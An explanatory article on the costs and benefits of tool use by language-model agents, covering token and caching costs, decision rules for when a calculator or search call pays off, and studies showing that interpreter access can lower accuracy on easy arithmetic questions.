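# Tool use by language-model agents: when a calculator, a retriever or a copilot model reduces errors and when it adds cost

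## What a tool call is and what it costs

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text one token (a piece of about four characters) at a time. On its own it cannot look up today's exchange rate, and it adds up a column of figures by the same process it uses to write prose. Developers work around both limits by giving the model tools, such as a calculator, a search engine, a store of notes or a second model (a copilot) that helps on request. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and outside software executes. The result is then added to the text that the model reads. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, acting, reading the result and acting again until it stops. A call can remove an error the model would have made alone, but every call uses tokens and takes time, and some introduce new errors.

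### One small task, from question to answer

Suppose a user gives an agent three receipts, for €18.40, €7.25 and €42.10, and asks for the total in dollars. The agent has a currency lookup and a calculator. The developer's software sends the model a request containing the instructions, the descriptions of both tools and the question. The model replies with a call, which gives the name of the lookup tool and its arguments (euros to dollars), and then stops. The software runs the lookup, gets a rate of, say, 1.16, and sends a second request containing everything in the first plus the call and its result. The model then writes a calculator call with the expression (18.40 + 7.25 + 42.10) × 1.16. The software evaluates it and sends a third request, again with everything so far, and the model answers that the total is $78.59. The loop ends because that reply contains no call.

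When an agent uses a tool, the model only writes the call, and other software runs it. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a tool as a name, a description, a list of parameters and an executable function *e*. The model sees the first three but not the function. It writes a call with a name and arguments, the software computes the result *r* = *e*(arguments), and the model continues generating from a context (all the text it reads for one request) that now includes both the call and *r*. The model therefore has to choose a tool from its description, and if the description is poor, it can learn what the tool does only by trying it.

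Two variations affect how calls are counted later. First, *Tool use with Claude* from Anthropic explains that a single reply may contain several calls. The receipts agent could have asked for the sum and the exchange rate together, since neither depends on the other, and multiplied them afterwards. Second, some tools, such as web search, can run on the model provider's servers, where one request from the developer may trigger several searches before a reply comes back.

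### Calculators, search engines and notes

A calculator, in the broad sense, is any tool that computes an exact result from an expression or short program that the model supplies. It takes almost no compute and doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, but it can't check whether the expression is right. If the model leaves out the €7.25 receipt, the calculator returns $70.18, which is the wrong answer even though the arithmetic is correct.

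A web retriever is much less predictable. Hallinan and colleagues contrast currency conversion, which takes inputs in a fixed structure, with search, which takes a free string whose wording changes the results. They add that even the makers of a search engine often do not know the best way to use it. Much of what a search returns may be irrelevant, but basic search still puts all of it into the model's context, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. The same page describes Claude as answering without a search when a request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts or basic science. Developers can instruct Claude to search more or less often, or cap the number of searches.

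Retrievers can also read from the agent's own notes, such as summaries of past tasks, saved facts and records of what failed. There is usually no fee per lookup, but the store holds only what somebody put there, and some of it may be out of date. *Toward Efficient Agents*, a survey by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), warns that a memory which returns weakly relevant entries or stale facts can raise the total cost of a run even as recall improves. Many systems also make extra model calls to write and reorganise the notes. Lookups can take little time if the agent makes few of them. Agent S2, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer, consults its records of earlier tasks once, at the start, sometimes along with a web search. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that this step took about 3% of the total task time.

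### What a call costs

A tool call has several kinds of cost, only one of which is billed as a charge for the tool. The prices here are from Anthropic's *Pricing* page as of October 2026.

- The model reads the tool descriptions on every request, whether or not it calls anything. Offering Claude Sonnet 5.5 any tool at all adds 286 tokens, before the description of the tool itself; a full set of browser controls adds about 6,600. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* puts a typical setup that connects five workplace services at about 55,000 tokens before any work begins.
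- The call is output, and on Sonnet 5.5 output costs five times as much as input ($10 against $2 per million tokens). A sum is short. A program may not be.
- The result is input. An exchange rate takes a few tokens, an average web page about 2,500 and a research paper in PDF about 125,000.
- Each call needs at least one more round trip to the model, which for a trivial question can exceed the work of answering it.
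- The user waits while all this happens.
- Some tools carry a fee of their own: $10 per 1,000 web searches, on top of the tokens.
- The call and its result stay in the context and lengthen every later request.
- The call is one more place where the run can fail.

When agents operate a computer, most of the waiting time comes from the model. Abhyankar and colleagues timed two such agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 desktop tasks. Clicks and keystrokes took 1.6% of the time for S2 and 0.7% for GTA1. Planning took 53% for S2 and 75% for GTA1, and most of the remainder went on further model calls that checked or chose between actions. Few tools are as fast as a click, so a slow search or a long computation would take a larger share of the time.

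A tool call can fail with or without reporting an error. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the errors that a web search can report: too many requests, an invalid query, a query that is too long, or a service that is down. Claude will retry a faulty call two or three times with corrections before giving up, and each retry adds another round trip. A search that finds nothing useful reports no error, and neither does a calculator given the wrong expression. Anthropic's documentation also says that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from.

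Yang and colleagues compress the costs into one line:

cost of an agent ≈ α*N* + tool cost + memory cost + retry cost

Here *N* is the number of tokens that the model generates and α is the cost of each, in money or time. The other terms, for tools, memory and retries, each drop out when the agent doesn't use them. Whether a call is worthwhile depends on how these costs compare with the error it removes. The formula is a fair checklist, but it has no explicit term for the input, which often accounts for most of the cost of a long run.

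### Why a provider bills the same text many times

The usual interface to a model keeps no working memory between requests, so the software must resend everything the model should take into account. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each new prompt consists of the whole previous prompt followed by the latest call and result (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The total amount of data sent over a conversation therefore grows with the square of its length.

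For example, an agent on Sonnet 5.5 might start with a 3,000-token request containing instructions, tool descriptions and the question, then fetch web pages one at a time, each adding 2,500 tokens. To keep the sums short, this example excludes the model's own output. If the agent fetches one page, it sends 3,000 tokens and then 5,500, or 8,500 in total. If it fetches ten, it makes eleven requests, the last with 28,000 tokens, and the provider bills 170,500 input tokens. The model processes the first page ten times and the last page once, because each request includes all the pages fetched so far. In general, if the starting prompt has *P* tokens and each of *k* calls adds *r* tokens, the total input is (*k* + 1)*P* + *rk*(*k* + 1)/2.

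| Pages fetched | Tokens of distinct text | Input tokens billed | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,500 | 8,500 | $0.017 | $0.014 |
| 10 | 28,000 | 170,500 | $0.341 | $0.099 |
| 20 | 53,000 | 588,000 | $1.176 | $0.240 |

The last column shows the effect of prompt caching, in which the provider stores its computation for the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt starts the same way. On Sonnet 5.5, reading cached text costs $0.20 per million tokens, and caching new text for five minutes costs $2.50 per million. The figures hold only if the earlier text is still cached at every request.

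*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 to 50 or more calls in a session as routine for coding and research agents, and Yang and colleagues mention research problems that can take 600 searches. In Lumer and colleagues' tests of web-research agents on four models, caching cut the cost by 41 to 80%, depending on the model. Most of that saving came from caching a fixed 10,000-token block of instructions, so the range may not apply to an agent with short instructions and long search results. Waiting time improved less, and with GPT-4o, the first token arrived about 9% later when the entire context was cached than with no caching.

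Caching is also easy to break. It works only when the new prompt starts with an exact copy of the old one, so adding a tool halfway through a conversation forces the provider to process everything again. Bolin describes a similar bug in Codex, which at first lost its cache because it listed some external tools in a varying order.

Even a cheap token takes up space in the model's context window, the most text it can handle in one request. Bolin notes that an agent making hundreds of calls can fill the window. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. Long histories also slow the agent down. Abhyankar and colleagues found that a late step could take three times as long as an early one because the model had to read the record of all the steps before it.

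### Why step counts from different studies do not match

In the simplest sense, a step is one action and its result, so the receipts run took two steps. *AgentCompass* (2026), an evaluation system for agents, defines a step as one model generation plus any tool call that follows from it. Under that definition the final answer also counts, and the run took three steps. *AgentAtlas* (2026) calls one action plus its result a "turn" and numbers turns from zero. Bolin explains that at OpenAI a turn lasts from the user's message to the final answer, so the whole run is one turn.

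The number of tool calls alone is not a reliable measure of cost. If the receipts agent asks for the sum and the rate together and then multiplies, it makes three calls in the same two rounds. *RS-Claw* (2026), a study of agents for satellite imagery, divides the number of calls an agent makes by the number in a reference solution. Against a two-call reference, this agent would score 1.5 and seem wasteful, though it made no extra request to the model. Yang and colleagues found that other papers count model calls, reasoning steps, trials or the branches of a search, and they consider inconsistent metrics an open problem for the field.

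Steps also differ in what they contain. On one task, setting up a restricted user account on a computer, S2 took 50 steps and GTA1 took 54, but GTA1 needed almost twice as long. A GTA1 step includes several parallel planning calls, then another model call to choose between the plans. The number of steps a task requires also depends on how actions are counted. Abhyankar and colleagues report that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. They listed the necessary steps in two ways, either with every action separate or with actions grouped when a person could perform them after looking at the screen once.

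Step counts also depend on the type of task. *AgentCompass* reports around four steps for scientific reasoning tasks and often tens for software engineering, where agents repeatedly read files, edit them and run tests. A low count doesn't mean that a run went well. In *SceneActBench* (2026), agents edit code for a 3D scene and can render it to check their work. One agent stopped after 8 steps without checking and got every direction wrong. Another checked four times, stopped at step 19 and recovered all the movable objects. A third continued to the 80-step limit and recovered none. These three runs were hand-picked, but they show that a step count should be reported with a score. Step counts are useful for comparing agents within one study, where the definition of a step is the same. Tokens, money and time are better for comparisons between studies, provided that each study says what it included.

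### Two test sets and the early history

Research on tool use often relies on two test sets. GSM8K is a collection of school arithmetic word problems. HotpotQA is a collection of questions whose answers depend on facts from two or more Wikipedia passages.

Three papers set the pattern for tool use in 2022 and 2023. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model, to alternate written thoughts with actions on a simple Wikipedia interface. On HotpotQA this scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% the model reached by chain of thought, which means writing out its reasoning with no tool. On a fact-checking test it scored higher than chain of thought, 60.9% to 56.3%. In a sample of the HotpotQA failures, the paper traced 23% of those with Wikipedia to searches that returned nothing useful, and 56% of those without it to invented facts or reasoning. A month later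 came *PAL* (2022), in which the model writes a program and a Python interpreter computes the answer. With OpenAI's Codex model of the time, it beat PaLM-540B with chain of thought by 15 percentage points on GSM8K, although the comparison changes the model as well as the method. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a handful of examples per tool to train a model to choose which tool to call, when, and with what arguments. The reason given was that language models struggled with arithmetic and factual lookup, where much smaller programs did well. Models are now far better at arithmetic without a tool, so a calculator has fewer errors left to remove, but each call still adds tokens and a round trip.

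## What theory says about when a call pays

Suppose an agent would answer a question correctly with probability *p*₀ on its own and with probability *p*₁ if it made a certain call. A right answer is worth *V* dollars, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the call costs *c* dollars, counting the user's waiting time as well as tokens and fees. On average the call adds *V*(*p*₁ − *p*₀), so the agent should make it when

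*V*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *c*

For example, suppose a right answer is worth $0.50 and a search costs $0.05. If the search raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 90%, it adds $0.10 on average, which is more than it costs. If the model already gets such questions right 97% of the time, even a search that never failed would add only $0.015. The gain in accuracy can't be more than 1 − *p*₀, because *p*₁ can't be more than 1. If *p*₀ is known to be high enough for a certain kind of question, the agent can therefore rule out a call without an estimate of *p*₁.

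If a wrong answer does harm, *V* is the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one, so more calls are worthwhile. The cost *c* depends on timing. A search costs more at the start of a long run than at the end, because its result stays in the context and many later requests include it.

### Need, utility and affordability

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision to call a tool into need, utility and affordability. A model needs the tool on a question if its score without the tool falls below an acceptable level. Utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it, and it can be negative. A call is affordable if its utility justifies its cost. Need limits utility, because a call can't improve a perfect score, but need doesn't guarantee utility. For example, a model asked about a letter that was never published will fail alone and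 will probably fail with a web search too.

A call can repair a wrong answer, but it can also spoil a right one. If it repairs a share *r* of the answers that would have been wrong and spoils a share *s* of those that would have been right, then

*p*₁ − *p*₀ = *r*(1 − *p*₀) − *s* *p*₀

If a search corrects half of a model's wrong answers and spoils a tenth of its right ones, it raises accuracy by 26 percentage points on questions the model gets right 40% of the time, but lowers it by 4 points on questions the model gets right 90% of the time. The gain falls to zero when the model's accuracy without search is about 83%, so above that level the agent should not search even if searching is free.

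*ToolGate* (2026), a paper on agents that answer questions about images, connects the choice of whether to call a tool to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information. In the classical theory, free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected score, because the reasoner can ignore whatever doesn't help. This guarantee doesn't hold for language models, and some searches in Wu and colleagues' tests made good answers worse.

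When an agent can make only *K* calls, Wu and colleagues' rule is to use them on the questions with the largest positive gains. Suppose an agent has two calls for four questions, with gains of 5, 60, 30 and −10 points. Using the calls on the first two questions gains 65 points, while using them on the second and third gains 90. Even with four calls, the agent should leave one unused, because a call on the last question would lose 10 points. The choice is harder when the agent sees the questions one at a time, because it must decide about the first before seeing the others.

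### Twenty operations in a row

Many tasks succeed only if every step is right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the standard formula for such tasks. If each of *N* steps fails independently with probability ε, the chance of success is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN).

A model that gets each arithmetic operation right 99% of the time when working alone would complete a task with twenty operations correctly 82% of the time. If it passed every operation to a calculator and 99.9% of the calls succeeded, its success rate on the whole task would rise to 98%. If it got 2% of the calls wrong, that rate would fall to 67%.

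| Success per operation | 5 operations | 20 operations | 50 operations | 100 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A calculator call can fail 2% of the time even if the calculator never makes a mistake. If the model writes the right expression 99% of the time and copies the result correctly into its working 99% of the time, the call succeeds only about 98% of the time. Calling the tool reduces errors only if the whole call, including writing it and using the result, is more reliable than the step it replaces. Part of the loss here is protocol overhead, which is the accuracy lost through the format and procedure of calling.

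An agent can call the calculator for some operations and do the rest itself. Suppose that five of the twenty operations are hard, with 95% success unaided, and fifteen are easy, with 99.9%. Working alone, the model completes the task 76% of the time. If calls succeed 99% of the time, calling for every operation raises this to 82%. Calling only for the five hard operations raises it to 94%, with a quarter of the calls. On the easy operations the calculator adds errors, because the model alone is more reliable than the call.

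### Cost per right answer

A more accurate agent can still cost more per right answer. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the cost-of-pass as the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, this is the expected cost of a right answer, because an agent with success rate *R* needs 1/*R* attempts on average. If the agent can't solve the problem at all, the cost is infinite.

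A tool lowers the cost-of-pass only when it raises the success rate by a larger proportion than it raises the cost of an attempt. Suppose an attempt at the twenty-operation task costs $0.10 unaided and $0.13 with the calculator. The unaided agent succeeds 82% of the time, so each right answer costs about $0.122. With the calculator it succeeds 98% of the time, but each right answer costs about $0.133, because the calculator raises the success rate by a fifth and the cost of an attempt by 30%.

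The decision rule can lead to a different choice than cost-of-pass on the same figures. The calculator adds about 16 points of accuracy for $0.03, so by the decision rule it pays whenever a right answer is worth more than about $0.18. Cost-of-pass suits a user who can tell for free that an answer is wrong and run the agent again, while the decision rule suits one who has to accept the result of a single attempt. Someone adding up a tax return would normally want the more accurate agent, even though its right answers cost about a cent more each.

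Retrying also works only if a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. An agent with 82% accuracy across a test set might get the same 82% of questions right every time, in which case more attempts would add cost but no right answers. Erol and colleagues avoid this by defining the measure separately for each problem and estimating the success rate from repeated attempts.

*Efficient Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) applied the measure to agents on GAIA, a set of questions that usually take several steps of research. When a simple browser replaced a tool that fetched only the static parts of a web page, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 58.2%, and the cost per right answer rose from $1.32 to about $1.59. In a separate comparison, when the agent searched five sources instead of two, accuracy rose to 59.4%, and the cost per right answer fell to $0.81. The accuracy gains were eight and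 ten questions out of 165, so chance may account for part of them. The prices date from May 2025, but the figures show that a better tool can either raise or lower the cost per right answer.

### What tools add in principle

Several papers prove that some models can do things with some tools that they could not do alone. These proofs do not establish how often a particular agent succeeds.

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) studies models that alternate between writing text and running code. Its first proof uses a black box that returns a random but fixed string of *m* bits for each input. A model that can query the box always gets the string, while a model without access has to guess and has a 2⁻ᵐ chance of being right, which is practically zero for 256 bits. This is an extreme case of needing a tool, because no amount of thinking improves the guess.

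Their second argument is closer to everyday use. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write. A model doing the same checks in prose would need tokens in proportion to the number of checks, and would run out of context long before it finished. So for any token budget, there are some problems that a model can solve by writing a program but not by working through them in text.

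Lin and Xu also argue that a model with a tool can do everything the same model does without one, since it could always choose not to call. This holds for what the model could do, but in practice a model that calls on half of its attempts has only the other half left for pure-text solutions. In their test on 512 hard competition problems, with 256 attempts at each, 15.4% of the problems were solved only by a trained tool-using version of Qwen3-8B, and 1.8% only by the text-only model.

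For retrieval, the corresponding limit is on memory. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, 2025) prove that the number of facts a model can memorise depends on its number of parameters (trained numbers). A model that learns to query a database can recall any number of facts without growing. They confirmed the pattern by training small models on invented facts about people. When the models memorised the facts, the size needed for 95% recall grew in proportion to the number of facts. With a database, the required size stopped growing once there were enough facts. Below that point, even the models with a database tended to memorise the facts instead of learning to look them up, as Odonnat (2026) explained in a talk on the work.

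The theorem assumes a database that returns the right fact for the right query. It gives a good reason to expect low *p*₀ on obscure facts, but little basis for estimating *p*₁ for a web search, which may return ten pages that contradict each other. A model needs less capacity to memorise facts that follow a pattern than unrelated ones, so counting facts overstates the need for a retriever.

Other results use the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a fixed set of rules and an unlimited tape that it can read and write. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) study recurrent models, which read text in order and keep a summary of fixed size. They show that a tool with finite memory and a finite set of commands and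 replies adds almost nothing in principle, because a slightly larger model could do the tool's work internally. Giving the model a tape with no size limit makes the combination Turing complete.

By this standard, an unlimited notebook adds a new kind of computation, but an eight-digit calculator doesn't, because a larger model could include all the calculator's answers in its fixed rules. The theorem covers only the working memory that model would need, not the size of its rules. For products of two eight-digit numbers, the rules would need about 10¹⁶ entries. Zubić and colleagues say their results don't apply to what a model can learn or how well it performs.

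### Splitting the work without a calculator

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves similar results for transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A single transformer that stores numbers with finite precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with chain of thought. Each extra "+1" in 1 + 1 + 1 + … changes the answer, but rounding errors eventually stop the transformer from telling the longer expressions apart.

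An agent built from the same kind of transformer can get past this limit. Qiao and colleagues' agent has a memory, one transformer that decides whether to continue, and another that performs one small operation at a time. Simple software finds the relevant text in the memory and replaces it with the result. Each pass through the loop reproduces one step of a Turing machine, so the agent is Turing complete. The tools in this proof only move text, and the added power comes from the loop and the memory.

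They tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators each. In one condition, a model received the whole expression and had to answer in a single reply, which could include written reasoning. In the other, an agent reduced the expression one operation at a time. For 15/5 + 19/3, the model first chose which operator to handle, and software fetched 15/5. The model then computed 3, and software wrote it back, leaving 3 + 19/3. Two more rounds gave 28/3. GLM4.5-air, an open-weight model, was 72.92% accurate with a single reply and 83.38% accurate as a stepwise agent.

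The agent had no calculator and the language model did each operation itself, so the improvement came from splitting the work. Of the agent's 216 errors, 66 were arithmetic mistakes, so a calculator that the model always used correctly could have added at most about 5 points. Another 60 errors came from choosing operators in the wrong order, which a calculator can't fix.

The agent's remaining 90 errors were replies that were in the wrong format or hit the length limit, compared with 11 for the single reply. Splitting the work into more calls created more opportunities for such failures, but it removed far more mathematical errors, which fell from 341 to 126. On short expressions the agent sometimes matched the single reply or did worse, but at 30 operators it was ahead by 35 points with GLM4.5-air, 23 with Llama3.1-8B and 18 with Qwen3-8B.

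The two conditions had different token budgets. The single reply could use at most 1,024 tokens, while the agent could use 512 for each decision and each operation, which meant about 60 replies for an expression with 30 operators. Length limits can't directly explain most of the single reply's errors, since only 11 of the 352 involved truncation or bad format. But the comparison doesn't show how well a single reply would do with the agent's total budget, and the agent made many more requests to achieve its higher accuracy.

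### Dependent errors and unknown probabilities

The calculation that gave 82% assumes that errors are independent. If the model instead misreads one task in a hundred, gets every operation in that task wrong, and makes no other mistakes, it still gets 99% of operations right, but it also gets 99% of whole tasks right. A calculator would not change this result, because the model would send it the wrong expressions. Accuracy on single operations is therefore not enough to predict how much a tool will help on a long task.

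*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) calculates the chance that every step succeeds without assuming that the steps are independent. It multiplies the chance that the first step succeeds by the chance that the second succeeds given the first, and so on. This is always correct, but it requires measuring the conditional chances, which may differ between tasks.

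Formatting errors are one likely source of dependence between errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), which recommends splitting tasks into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way, warns that a badly formatted reply may be a sign of bad reasoning. Software that repairs a malformed call and runs it may therefore execute a wrong one.

The formula also assumes that a single wrong step ruins the answer. An agent that corrected half of its errors would complete the twenty-operation task 90% of the time instead of 82%. But one error can also lead to others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a retrieved statement can introduce a false assumption, which stays in the agent's memory and is reused by another agent. In one recorded run, an agent sent its question to the wrong colleague and spent the remaining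 81 turns waiting for a reply.

To repair an error, an agent must also act on the signs of it. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample left out successful runs, it can't show how often agents recover, but it shows that useful information can reach an agent and still have no effect.

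The most serious gap in the decision rule is that an agent doesn't know *p*₀ or *p*₁. *ToolGate* points out that a single run shows the agent's answer with the call or without it, but not both. Researchers can run every question both ways, as Wu and colleagues did, but an agent at work would have to make the call to learn whether it should have.

The agent has to estimate *p*₀, its chance of being right without a search, and most of the loss comes from large overestimates. Suppose a search gives a 95% chance of a right answer and costs a tenth of what the answer is worth. The agent should then search whenever *p*₀ is below 85%. If it overrates itself by 10 points, it will skip the search on questions where its true chance is between 75% and 85%, and on average lose at most a tenth of the answer's value. If it is 90% sure of an answer that has only a 20% chance of being right, skipping the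 search loses 65% of the value.

*p*₁ is harder to estimate than *p*₀ because it depends not only on the model and the question but also on what the tool will return and what the model will do with it. Wu and colleagues found the same difference in practice. Their predictions of need from a model's internal activity were useful, but their predictions of utility were much less reliable.

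## Comparisons with and without a calculator

The most direct way to test a calculator's effect is to run the same model on the same questions with and without it. In these experiments the calculator is often a Python interpreter, and calling it is usually optional for the model. Most comparisons therefore measure the effect of offering a tool, which can differ a lot from the effect of calling it.

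### Easy and hard questions on GSM8K

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Each model answered every question eight times without tools, then eight more times with a Python interpreter available. A question counted as easy for a model if at least half of its answers without tools were right, and as hard otherwise.

For the six frontier models, access to the interpreter lowered average accuracy on easy questions from 93.2% to 86.4% and raised it on hard questions from 16.4% to 46.0%. The models called it almost as often on easy questions, with an average of 0.53 calls per question, as on hard ones, with 0.58. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models can't distinguish questions that need the tool from those that don't, and that needless calls lower accuracy by filling the context with unhelpful text.

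Results vary widely between models around these averages. The table shows the six frontier models and four of the smaller ones. Its last column averages the easy and hard results, weighted by the number of questions in each group.

| Model | Easy questions, without → with | Hard questions, without → with | Calls per question (easy, hard) | Change over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 11.2% → 17.0% | 0.10, 0.20 | −3.8 points |
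| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% → 86.5% | 11.9% → 62.9% | 0.86, 0.88 | −2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% → 72.8% | 23.4% → 68.5% | 0.44, 0.33 | +33.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3% → 94.2% | 9.0% → 20.1% | 0.98, 1.26 | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% → 79.7% | 16.9% → 52.8% | 0.68, 0.69 | −9.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 95.2% → 90.2% | 26.1% → 54.5% | 0.09, 0.10 | −2.1 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 89.9% → 96.9% | 19.3% → 52.7% | 1.20, 1.83 | +10.0 |
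| ReTool-32B | 98.1% → 91.8% | 13.0% → 12.2% | 3.09, 2.90 | −6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% → 64.2% | 21.9% → 17.6% | 1.00, 0.99 | −25.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% → 39.4% | 23.2% → 8.9% | 0.70, 0.58 | −43.2 |

With the interpreter, the frontier models gained between 6 points (GPT-5.2) and 51 points (Gemini 3 Pro) on hard questions. Three models did worse on hard questions when they had it: the two Llama models and, by less than a point, ReTool-32B, even though its developers had trained it to use tools. SimpleTIR-7B gained on both groups of questions. Its developers had also trained it to use tools, but with a filter that discarded runs containing empty turns.

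### How sorting can create gains and losses

This design can make a calculator seem to change scores when it has no effect. Suppose a model has exactly a 50% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right. Over eight runs, it will do better on some questions than others by luck. About 637 questions will end up in the easy group, with an average score of 61%, and the other 363 in the hard group, with an average of 31%. If the model is then given a calculator that it never uses and is run again, it will score about 50% on both groups, because the questions were all equally difficult. The calculator will seem to have lowered scores by 11 points on easy questions and raised them by 19 on hard ones.

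An unusually high or low score is partly luck, so a repeat measurement tends to land closer to the average, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. The usual remedy is to sort the questions with one set of runs and measure the unaided score with another. Zeng and colleagues describe only one set, eight runs that both sorted the questions and supplied the baseline. Some of the loss on easy questions and some of the gain on hard ones would therefore have appeared even if the interpreter had no effect.

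The average over all questions doesn't have this problem, because the good and bad luck cancel. In the example, 637 questions losing 11 points balance 363 questions gaining 19. By this measure, five of the six frontier models lost between 2 and 10 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 33. Zeng and colleagues give group sizes for 15 of their models, 13 of which did worse overall with the interpreter. So the interpreter did harm most models in this experiment, whatever effect the sorting had.

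The same arithmetic limits how much of each result luck can explain. GPT-5.2 had 1,260 easy questions and only 59 hard ones. If its whole gain of 5.8 points on the hard questions were luck, the matching loss on the easy ones would be less than 0.3 points, but the actual loss was 4.3. So for strong models, the losses on easy questions are mostly real. The gains on hard questions are much less certain, because those groups are small and made up of questions on which the model may have been unlucky.

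GLM-4.6 made 0.10 calculator calls per hard question, so at least 90% of its runs included no call. Even if every call had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the calls could have added at most 10 points, but the score rose by 28. At least 18 points must therefore come from luck in the sorting or from another difference between the two conditions, such as the instructions.

Tool calls can't fully account for some of the losses either. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test on 60 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 lost 24 points on the questions that counted as easy for it but made only 0.13 calls per question, so extra context from needless calls could account for at most 13 of those points. There were only 13 such questions, so luck may have played a part here too.

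Claude Haiku 4.5 should be considered separately because its low unaided score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, probably reflects a problem with answer format or grading. Its two unaided scores combine to 36%, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, reaches 96% in the same experiment. Including Claude Haiku 4.5 changes the interpreter's average effect on overall accuracy from a 4.4-point drop to an apparent 1.9-point gain across all six frontier models.

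### A better sort

Zeng and colleagues also ran a version that largely avoids the sorting problem. They had models answer each GSM8K and AIME question 1,024 times without tools, grouped the questions into 11 bands by score, and ran eight separate trials with the interpreter. With 1,024 runs, chance typically shifts a question's score by less than two percentage points.

The pattern held for some models. Qwen3-8B gained most on questions that it got right 20 to 40% of the time unaided, and lost accuracy on those it got right more than about 80% of the time. Losses began at around 90% for ReTool-32B and around 70% for Qwen2.5-32B. These break-even points are not far from the 83% in the earlier search example. For the models that Zeng and colleagues examined most closely, unaided accuracy was above 90% on more than half of the questions, so a small loss on those questions can outweigh a large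 gain elsewhere.

The interpreter lowered accuracy in every band for three other models, the two Llamas and Qwen2.5-7B. Under the eight-run sort, Qwen2.5-7B had seemed to gain 14 points on hard questions. Luck in the first sort is a likely reason for the difference, but the conditions may also have changed between experiments. Qwen3-8B's easy and hard scores with the interpreter combine to 94.6% on GSM8K. In the comparison with models that Zeng and colleagues trained to make fewer calls, the same untrained model scores 86.1% and makes about four times as many calls.

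The better comparisons support the idea that tools help most on questions a model gets right only some of the time. They don't support a single threshold for all models, and some models should not have had the interpreter.

### Small models with one call per operation

In *Doing Less with More* (Garimella, Srivastava and Sheth, 2026), Phi4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, lost 15 points when given four arithmetic tools, even though it never called any of them. The study used several methods to evaluate 1,000 expressions, such as 78 × (186 − 172), from a set of school word problems. In one condition, a small model had to reply with only the answer. In another, it had tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division and was told to make one call per operation. The baseline was ordinary Python code with no language model.

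| Method | Accuracy | Time per expression | Model replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 100% | 0.007 ms | none |
| Ordinary code calling the four tools | 100% | 2.25 ms | none |
| Granite 4 3B alone | 92.9% | 154 ms | 1 |
| Granite 4 3B with tools | 98.0% | 1,127 ms | usually 2–3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B with tools | 99.9% | 6,834 ms | usually 2–3 |
| Phi4-mini alone | 81.8% | 205 ms | 1 |
| Phi4-mini with tools | 66.3% | 197 ms | 1 |
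| Llama 3.2 3B alone | 74.3% | 157 ms | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B with tools | 21.2% | 1,510 ms | usually 2–3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B alone | 44.6% | 63 ms | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B with tools | 4.3% | 1,797 ms | usually 2–3 |

These figures are for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. Allowing some randomness changed accuracy by less than four points.

Only Granite showed a clear gain here. The tools cut its failures from 71 to 20 per thousand, but each expression took about seven times as long. Qwen3.5-4B did even better with them, but Garimella and colleagues have no score for it without tools because it often exceeded their 30-second limit when answering directly. Both models made about 1.2 tool calls per expression, close to the average number of operations.

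The Llama models often made errors when calling the tools, and the smaller one reached the limit of six replies on about 9% of expressions. Their main problem, however, was the format of their replies. Garimella and colleagues accepted only a bare number, and 740 of the 788 failures by Llama 3.2 3B with tools were replies in some other form, so most of this loss is protocol overhead. Some of the rejected replies may well have contained the right answer inside a sentence. The model's wrong numbers fell from 249 without tools to 45 with them. By contrast, almost all of Phi4-mini's failures with tools were wrong numbers. The longer instructions and tool descriptions seem to have made its own arithmetic worse.

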